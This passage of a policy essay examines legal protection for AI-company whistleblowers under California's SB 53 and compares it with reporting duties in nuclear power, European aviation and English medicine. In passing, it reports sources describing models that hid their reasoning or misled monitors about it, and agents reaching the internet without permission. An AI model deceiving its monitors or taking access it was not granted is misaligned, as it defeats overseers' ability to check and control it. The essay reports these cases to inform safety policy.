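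Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. The engineer suspects a danger that may not violate any law. If she told the Attorney General in detail how her company tests its models, SB 53 ought to prevent the company from punishing her, but the federal immunity might not apply.

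Many employees probably worry more about money. In 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms that had put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's shares at risk. Bullock and Arnold point out that this did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose them, and another company could offer similar terms to people the statutes don't protect.

Shares also tie current employees to their companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% ($245,000 to $317,000) is equity. A court could probably award a dismissed employee the equity she lost, but the statutes don't mention equity, and she could wait years for a judgment.

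Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, which many American technology companies use, generally has at most 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Those who leave will find it hard to pursue a lawsuit in California from abroad. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their reports.

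### Proving retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her former coworkers will draw their own conclusions.

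They may be slightly too pessimistic about the law. If California's rules covered her report, she would need to show only that it contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would have to give clear and convincing evidence for its explanation. It would be harder to show that the rules applied. A danger to children from a chatbot is unlikely to be a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the launch broke some other law.

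Ganz and Koch want legislators to create a presumption of retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. SB 497, an existing California law, does this for some kinds of complaint, but Section 1107.1 does not. An employer could avoid such a presumption by waiting more than 90 days to retaliate.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three responded in an open letter to the company's safety committees and advisers (chronology in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

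OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) observed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not describe further what they had done.

The researchers deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.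 He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang gave a different account, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. She said that an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it by accident and reported it within minutes. The three writers support AI whistleblowers and openly criticise OpenAI. They also report that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

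Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information is shared outside the company, and an evaluator's agreement would mean little if any employee could hand over whatever they liked. But the company hasn't published evidence showing whether the researchers did anything like that. It may have good reasons, such as privacy or a possible lawsuit.

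Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not help them. Section 1107.1 does not protect disclosures to METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. The researchers' case would be stronger if they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to a manager and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. They have not clearly said so in public. They have described their actions as ordinary safety work, which suggests that the line between that work and whistleblowing may be the weakest point in the law.

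The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. OpenAI's new programme for outside evaluators depends on employees being willing to talk. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at the company. Altman has no legal obligation to comply with the request.

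### What employees tell journalists

Some people have spoken despite their fear. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees at more than one company feared that executives would put profits before safety.

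In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

The article shows that concerns about unreleased models do reach the public, even though outsiders can rarely examine those models. But an official would find it hard to act on these concerns, because readers don't know how many of the sources were employees, which models they had worked on or whether several were repeating the same rumour. A source who gave enough detail to answer these questions might also reveal their identity to the company.

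American law also generally doesn't protect people who talk to the press. Even Ganz and Koch advise legislators not to add such protection, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Anonymity is therefore these sources' main protection, and it works best for general worries that many people share. The engineer would be much easier to trace, because her finding is specific and only she knows about it.

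### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on how often employees expose wrongdoing comes from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each revealed about 13%.

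In 82% of the study's cases where the employee's name was known, the employee claimed that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed because they spoke up. Employees who kept their names secret may have suffered less.

In their 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch put the share of fraud that whistleblowers surface in other industries much higher, at 40%, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Their source is a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The 40% figure and the lower one probably measure different things. Surveys of fraud investigators often count every tip, including those from customers and suppliers, and cover many small thefts that would never appear in a study of large corporate scandals.

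Neither figure measures how often employees who know about a serious problem report it, which is the most relevant number here. Dyck, Morse and Zingales could only study frauds that somebody exposed, so their sample omits any that employees knew about but nobody exposed.

Employees may reveal a larger share of AI dangers than of frauds, because investors and journalists can find signs of fraud in a company's published accounts, while much of the evidence about an unreleased model stays inside the company. However, fraud is illegal, so an employee who finds it knows that someone has done wrong and can usually point to a document. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has a test result that experts might dispute.

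Some whistleblower laws also offer rewards, but none of the AI laws does. In health care, where federal law lets whistleblowers keep part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. A reward would be hard to design for AI because the government recovers money when it wins a fraud case, but not when a company fixes a dangerous model. Large payments could also encourage weak reports.

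### How likely is at least one report?

A danger comes to light if only one of the people who know about it speaks. Suppose that n people know, and that each independently reports it with probability p. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten people know about a problem and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 15%, the chance of a report would double to about 80%. If only three people knew, each with a 5% chance, it would be about 14%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the chance of a report depends on how widely a company shares its test results. A company that restricts access to prevent leaks, perhaps for good reasons, also reduces the number of people who could report a problem.

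The calculation assumes each person decides independently, but colleagues work for the same managers, hold shares in the same company and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose a recent firing has frightened everyone into silence in half of all companies, and each person in the other half has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report among ten people falls to 33%.

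| How the ten people's 5% average arises | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently with a 5% chance | 40% |
| A 10% chance each in half of companies, none in the rest | 33% |
| A 20% chance each in a quarter of companies, none in the rest | 22% |
| All ten always make the same decision | 5% |

In the last row, ten people are no better than one, because whatever silences one of them silences them all.

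Fear can also lower the average chance that an employee reports. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance from 5% to 2%, the chance that anyone reports falls from 40% to 18%, even if they still decide independently. The effect on colleagues may therefore matter more than the injustice to the person dismissed, and SB 53 was right to make judges consider it. Courage can spread in the same way. Each of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter was probably more willing to sign with the others than alone.

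### Can governments act on a report?

An employee may reasonably ask what her sacrifice would achieve. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen as a result. In a survey by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, none of the frontier lab employees who answered had much confidence that the government would act.

Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, so it is hard to tell how much weight this deserves. If ten randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, up to about 26% of the workforce could still be confident, at the usual 95% level of certainty. If a hundred did, the limit would be about 3%.

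California has given its Attorney General the main responsibility for employees' reports, and the office said in 2025 that it was hiring an AI expert. It has since investigated and sued OpenAI, which shows that it can pursue a large developer. It is less clear whether the office can judge a claim about biological weapons. To assess the engineer's logs, it would need someone who understands both pathogens and language models, and probably a laboratory or an evaluator that could repeat her test. The state appears to have said little publicly about whether it has either.

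After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the Attorney General can pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, where it could reach someone with the right expertise. But SB 53 doesn't require the office to acknowledge a report, investigate it by any deadline or tell the employee what happened. Her employer, however, must send monthly updates on reports made through its internal channel. An employee who reports to the state could therefore hear less than one who reports internally.

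From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report to the legislature and governor with anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports. If employees make very few reports, it will be hard to tell whether they have found few dangers or don't trust the Attorney General's office.

The European Union has set up more of what an employee would need to report a dangerous model. The AI Office's reporting channel has a secure inbox where officials can ask an anonymous whistleblower further questions, which they couldn't do with an unnamed source in a newspaper. Under the directive, authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can, for example, demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary,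 order a company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe.

If the engineer's managers ignored her finding, the AI Office might therefore be the most useful place to send it, at least if her company sells the model in Europe. The company would probably have breached its duty to revise its risk assessment, so she could report that as well as the danger. But three months is a long time to wait for an answer about a model already on sale. She would also be relying on a foreign regulator, while the law that protects her job covers reports to a state office that may not be able to test what she sends.

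## How nuclear power, aviation and medicine divide the duty

The engineer's choice would be easier if the law required her to report her finding and specified what her company must do with the report. Older hazardous industries have such rules, which assign some duties to the company and others to particular people in it.

### American nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) applies to companies that build or run nuclear facilities and to firms that supply them with safety-related parts, tests and analysis. A "deviation" is usually a departure from the technical requirements in the purchaser's contract. A deviation in a delivered part becomes a "defect" if the firm's evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.

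Nobody needs to have been hurt. If a supplier learns that it made a batch of valves from weaker steel than the contract specified, it must work out whether the valves could endanger a reactor, even if all of them still work. The process has three steps:

1. The firm evaluates the deviation within 60 days of discovering it, or sends the Commission an interim report by then.
2. If it finds a defect, it informs a director or "responsible officer" within five working days. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work.
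3. The officer notifies the Commission within two days and sends a written report within 30 days. The report must describe the hazard, where the defective parts are and what the firm is doing about them.

A firm that used all the time allowed would take about 69 days to give its first notice of a defect, although it is supposed to evaluate deviations "as soon as practicable". California allows only 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident. The 60 days for evaluation also start only when someone completes the document that first identifies the deviation, so a delay in completing it can delay the notice.

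An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the Commission faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations of most of Part 21 can be crimes. The officer may ask someone else to send the notice but remains responsible for it. An officer is excused from notifying only if they actually know that the Commission has already received written notice of the defect. This is a good answer to the volunteer's dilemma, because an officer can't just assume that a colleague has reported the defect.

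Part 21 does not make a junior engineer personally liable for failing to notify the Commission. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns, and gives employees who are punished 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

Because officers can be penalised only for what they know, they have a reason to avoid being told about defects. Part 21 reduces this problem by requiring firms to have procedures that bring defects to an officer's attention. Firms must also keep every evaluation for at least five years, including those that found no defect, and let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspect them. Inspectors can therefore check whether a concern was raised but never reached an officer.

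### European aviation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts a legal duty on far more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers, airport safety staff and the ground crews who fuel and load planes must all report certain "occurrences". An occurrence is any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected. They must report one if it may represent a significant risk and falls into a listed category, such as structural defects, fuel problems or near collisions. The European Commission keeps a more detailed list, so a mechanic who finds a crack doesn't have to work out from general principles whether to report it.

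The individual has 72 hours to report, normally to the employer, and the employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. An employer that identifies a risk in its analysis must send preliminary results within 30 days of the individual's report and, in principle, final results within three months. It must also correct the problem and tell its staff what it has done. People without a duty to report can use a voluntary system.

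Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu doubted that a legal duty to blow the whistle was feasible. A legal duty to report has proved feasible in aviation, partly because it is easier to fulfill than a duty to blow the whistle. A mechanic who finds a crack tells a designated person at work, as a routine part of the job, and the employer has to tell the state.

An employer may not treat employees or contractors badly because of what a report contains, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Governments must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The regulation calls this approach "just culture".

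A mechanic who stays silent is in a worse position than one who reports his own mistake. If he had a duty to report an event and deliberately did not, and a colleague's report of that event mentions him, he should lose his protection and face a penalty. Each country sets its own penalties.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that Europe's central database received 291,458 reports in 2019, compared with just over 200,000 in 2015. The number of reports grew faster than air traffic, but nobody could establish whether people were reporting everything they should. National authorities thought the reports gave an adequate picture of safety risks, while industry representatives said some occurrences still went unreported.

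Using the reports proved harder than collecting them. Authorities complained that processing reports left little time for analysis or follow-up. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after submission. The protections were also incomplete in practice. Only some countries had set up the body that is supposed to enforce just culture, and only four of 31 participants at an industry workshop knew whether their country had one.

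Accidents fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. The European Commission thought the regulation had probably helped but did not firmly conclude how much, since other safety measures were also in force. The effect of individuals' duty to report is even harder to isolate, because many national databases do not distinguish mandatory reports from voluntary ones.

### Medicine in England

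The Care Quality Commission's *Regulation 20* requires health and social care providers in England to be open with patients and to tell them about a "notifiable safety incident" as soon as reasonably practicable. Doctors, nurses and dentists also have a professional duty of candour as individuals, which bodies such as the General Medical Council enforce.

A notifiable safety incident is something unintended or unexpected that happens during care and that, in a healthcare professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or might cause at least moderate harm. The provider must apologise to the patient, explain what it knows, offer support and follow up in writing. The duty can apply before any harm appears, for example when a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and the effects may take days to show. But something must already have gone wrong in somebody's care, so the duty does not apply when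 a hospital finds a dangerous fault in a new machine before using it.

If a provider breaks the organisational duty, the CQC can fine it, prosecute it or cancel its registration. A clinician who conceals a mistake can lose the right to practise.

In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), only 23% of respondents thought that providers complied correctly with the organisational duty. This view was held by 39% of health and care professionals, 4% of patients and no family members. Some respondents said staff feared that by being candid they would admit liability and expose themselves to blame. Others described staff who tried to follow the process but got no support from senior managers.

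The exercise received only 261 responses, in a system with more than a million staff, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. It did not cover the professional duty, so we can't tell from it whether individuals keep their duty better than organisations do. Many respondents did not know that the two duties were different, and anyone who imposes both risks the same confusion.

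According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the British government decided in 2025 not to proceed for now with an individual duty in the health service to record, consider and respond to concerns about care. It thought the duty would be complex to enforce, would need significant resources and might damage candour and safety culture.

It has gone further on investigations. The Hillsborough Law, named after a 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people, would require public officials to be frank with inquiries, investigations and inquests. Capsticks' *Hillsborough Law Bill the headlines* describes this as the first statutory duty of candour on individuals that carries criminal sanctions. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It then went to the House of Lords,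 and the latest version on the UK Parliament website is dated 21 October.

This duty begins after something has gone wrong, so it would not have made the engineer report her finding. A similar duty on AI companies could be useful after an incident. California accuses OpenAI of withholding details from the state's investigators, and staff might be less willing to help withhold them if they were personally liable.

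### Comparison with SB 53

| | US nuclear power | EU aviation | Medicine in England | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess a possible danger | The firm | The employer, after staff report | The provider, relying on clinical opinion | The developer, largely as its own framework promises |
| Who must tell | A director or responsible officer | Named groups of staff, then the employer | The provider and individual clinicians | The developer |
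| Who receives the information | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The employer, then the aviation authority | The patient or family | Office of Emergency Services |
| What triggers an incident report before harm | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | A listed event that may represent a significant risk | An incident in care that might cause moderate harm or worse | Certain deception by a model |
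| Deadline | Two days after an officer learns of the defect | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 for the employer | As soon as reasonably practicable | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident threatens life |
| What can happen to a person who stays silent | Civil penalty for an officer who knew; prosecution if wilful | National penalties and loss of protection | Action by the professional regulator | Nothing under the act |

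The nuclear and aviation rules would probably both cover a danger like the engineer's, because they depend on what could happen. California could adopt a similar trigger without imposing a duty on individuals.

### The safety engineer under an aviation-style rule

Suppose California had copied the aviation rules for AI, and its list of reportable events included any test showing that a released model is more dangerous than its published assessment indicated. The engineer makes her discovery on Monday 1 March 2027. She must report it to a designated person at the company by Thursday 4 March. If she reports that day, the company must tell the state by Sunday 7 March, send preliminary results and its planned repairs by 3 April, and normally finish its analysis by 4 June.

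An employee who finds something on the list no longer has to decide whether the danger is grave enough to justify risking her career. She files a report, as she would each time a test produced such a result. Her manager can't accuse her of disloyalty for doing what the law requires. If the company dismissed her, it could not argue that she had no protection because she was only doing her job, since the rule would protect reports made as part of the job.

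The rule would also apply to colleagues who had seen the logs. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, where a report was worth four times its cost, ten people all stayed silent about 21% of the time. Now suppose that anyone who stays silent expects to pay a penalty s, whether or not a colleague reports. The chance that nobody speaks becomes

((c − s)/b)^(n/(n−1)),

where, as before, n people know, each values the report at b, and making it costs c. If s is 15% of b, the chance that all ten stay silent falls from 21% to about 8%.

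Better protection that reduced c by the same amount would have the same effect. If this simple model is roughly right, a legislature reluctant to punish engineers could get much of the benefit of a legal duty by making reports safer and easier to file. But the state can impose a penalty without the company's cooperation, while how well protection works depends partly on how managers behave.

A routine duty to report might also have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team saw agents misbehave but apparently did not recognise the danger. If a list of reportable events had included "a model reaches the internet without permission", the team would have had to report it anyway, and someone else might have understood the danger.

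### What is harder to copy in AI

Nuclear engineers can compare a valve with its specification, but nobody writes a complete specification for a language model. The developer's published risk assessment could partly take its place. If the developer reports that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons and a later test shows that it does, the difference would be a deviation that the company must evaluate. The engineer's finding fits this description well. Companies might respond by publishing vaguer assessments that are harder for later tests to contradict, so a regulator would have to set a minimum level of detail, as the European Code does for the reports it requires.

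AI engineers also have no licence to lose, whereas the professional duty in medicine depends on a regulator that can stop someone from practising. This difference matters less for an aviation-style rule, because the European Union also imposes the duty on ground crew and others according to the work they do. California could start from SB 53's definition of covered employees, but that definition is vague. This is already a problem when it is used to determine whom the law protects, and using it to determine whom the state could punish would be much less fair.

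The small number of frontier developers makes anonymity difficult. Aviation authorities remove names from reports and store each report among hundreds of thousands of others. But an official who read an anonymous report about a frontier model could probably guess which company it came from, and the company could often guess which employee had written it. However, an authority that supervised only a few companies could read every report and ask questions about it, which aviation authorities struggle to do.

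Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Aviation regulators across Europe can search the central database. This works because the details of a faulty fuel pump help other airlines and are of little use to an attacker, but the engineer's logs could help someone make a weapon. Reports about unreleased models might also reveal trade secrets or help a rival catch up. AI reports would therefore need a restricted channel and officials with security clearance. The Hillsborough bill may be a precedent, since the government agreed to include the intelligence services, with what Lawless calls a "secure process" for information that could affect national security.

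A close copy of Part 21 would also miss some unreleased models, because its main definition of a defect concerns parts that a supplier has already delivered. An AI version would have to cover internal use explicitly.

### Over-reporting and scapegoats

People who can be punished for silence may report everything, in case something trivial turns out to matter. This could make the public less safe. Suppose that AI companies produce 1,000 unusual test results a year, of which five reveal real dangers. Suppose also that officials can examine only 50 reports properly and can't tell in advance which are serious.

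| Rule | Dangers reported | Harmless results reported | Dangers officials examine, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty; staff report 60% of dangers and 1% of harmless results | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Duty that punishes honest mistakes; staff report 95% and 20% | 4.75 | 199 | 1.2 |
| Duty that punishes only deliberate silence; staff report 90% and 4% | 4.5 | 40 | 4.5 |

The harsh duty produces the most reports of real dangers, but officials examine the fewest of them. Aviation authorities complain that they have little time for analysis, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Still, a large number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, monitors the number as an indicator of changes in safety culture, and companies could do some of the sorting before reports reach the state.

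Immunity for people who report makes them more willing to admit mistakes, but it doesn't by itself discourage trivial reports. Employees stop reporting defensively when they know that nobody will punish them for honestly deciding something didn't need a report. Just culture provides both protections, because it also covers omissions and decisions that are reasonable for someone's training and experience. A legislature that copied only the immunity for reporters would omit the protection that best prevents over-reporting.

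Scapegoating is the stronger objection to individual duties in AI. After an attack, a company could blame the engineer who missed a 72-hour deadline and say little about the executives who understaffed her team and set a release date. She would face a criminal or disciplinary case with much less money for lawyers. Immunity helps if she reported late or made the original mistake herself, but it doesn't protect an employee who stayed silent because her manager had told her not to worry, unless a court accepts that her silence was an honest mistake.

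Even the aviation rules do not prevent victims from bringing civil claims or prosecutors from acting under national criminal law. The European Commission found that only seven countries had any arrangement between their aviation and judicial authorities about the use of reports, although the reports appeared to have been used only for safety.

The nuclear approach makes scapegoating less likely because the personal penalty for failing to notify falls on directors and officers. They are well paid for carrying responsibility, and they can usually stop a sale or order a repair. A frontier developer has only a few such people, so a regulator would know whom to ask. An engineer who finds a danger would still need protection for telling these directors and officers. Perhaps she should also have a duty to record her finding in a company log, with no penalty for an honest misjudgement.

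### Proposals for responsible officers and internal reporting

Several AI rules from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this arrangement. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at senior levels. At least one executive must support and monitor how the company manages that risk without running the research or product work that creates it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to name senior personnel responsible for compliance. Such rules give a regulator someone to question, but unlike Part 21, they do not make that person liable for concealing a danger.

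SB 53 partly resembles the nuclear model because a large developer's officers and directors must receive employees' anonymous reports every quarter. An officer who has read such a report can hardly deny knowing about the danger. To match the nuclear model, California would need to require a named officer to notify the state. Three months is also far too long to wait for a report when a model is already on sale.

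Companies themselves have begun to require more internal reporting, as in OpenAI's new escalation rules and the board reviews promised in the White House accord. An employee who ignored OpenAI's rules could presumably face discipline, much as a mechanic could for ignoring an airline's. But if the employee escalated a danger like the engineer's and an executive kept it quiet, the executive would not have broken any reporting duty under SB 53.
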